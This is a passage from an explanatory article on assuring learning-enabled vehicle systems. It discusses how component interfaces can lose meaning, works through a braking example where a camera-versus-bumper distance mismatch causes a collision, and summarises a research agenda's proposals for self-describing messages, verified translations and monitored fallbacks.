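- Operating conditions: a contract can restrict the car to dry roads in daylight without mentioning the network's internal signals. This narrows the assumption, but the guarantee still needs evidence, and a monitor has to detect when the conditions end.
- The whole driver: a statistical contract can state that the car avoids collisions on a given share of runs, using the testing methods described earlier. It needs no interface.

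### When an interface loses the meaning

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda by 14 researchers, argues for keeping readable interfaces, but warns that contracts are "insufficient" if those interfaces don't preserve the meaning of what passes through them. A perception component may report an uncertain observation as fact or leave a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. The planner's reasoning can then be formally correct but based on an inaccurate description.

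The braking example could fail this way without any component breaking its contract. Suppose perception measures distance from a camera behind the windscreen, but the planner takes it as the distance from the front bumper, which is 2 m closer to the obstacle. Both contracts use metres, so a check of units would pass. The estimate is within 3 m of the true distance from the camera, and the planner brakes at 50 m, as their contracts require. The extra 2 m raises the total from 48.3 m to 50.3 m, and the car hits the obstacle.

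The agenda therefore proposes that each message carry the information needed to interpret it. For the distance estimate, this would include the reference point, the time of measurement, a bound on the error and the conditions under which that bound holds. The component should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The agenda also proposes that engineers verify each translation between representations, such as from an image to an object list, because a wrong translation can match the interface's format and still invalidate the proof.

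This doesn't solve the problem with joint training, where the planner may not use the list even if it is complete and accurate. For that case, the agenda proposes limiting what the learned controller may do, with a monitor and a verified fallback like those described earlier. The paper reports no experiments on the complete arrangement and acknowledges that testing will remain necessary where nobody can prove that a description matches the physical world. The monitor also depends on that description, so it can't react to a pedestrian who is missing from it.
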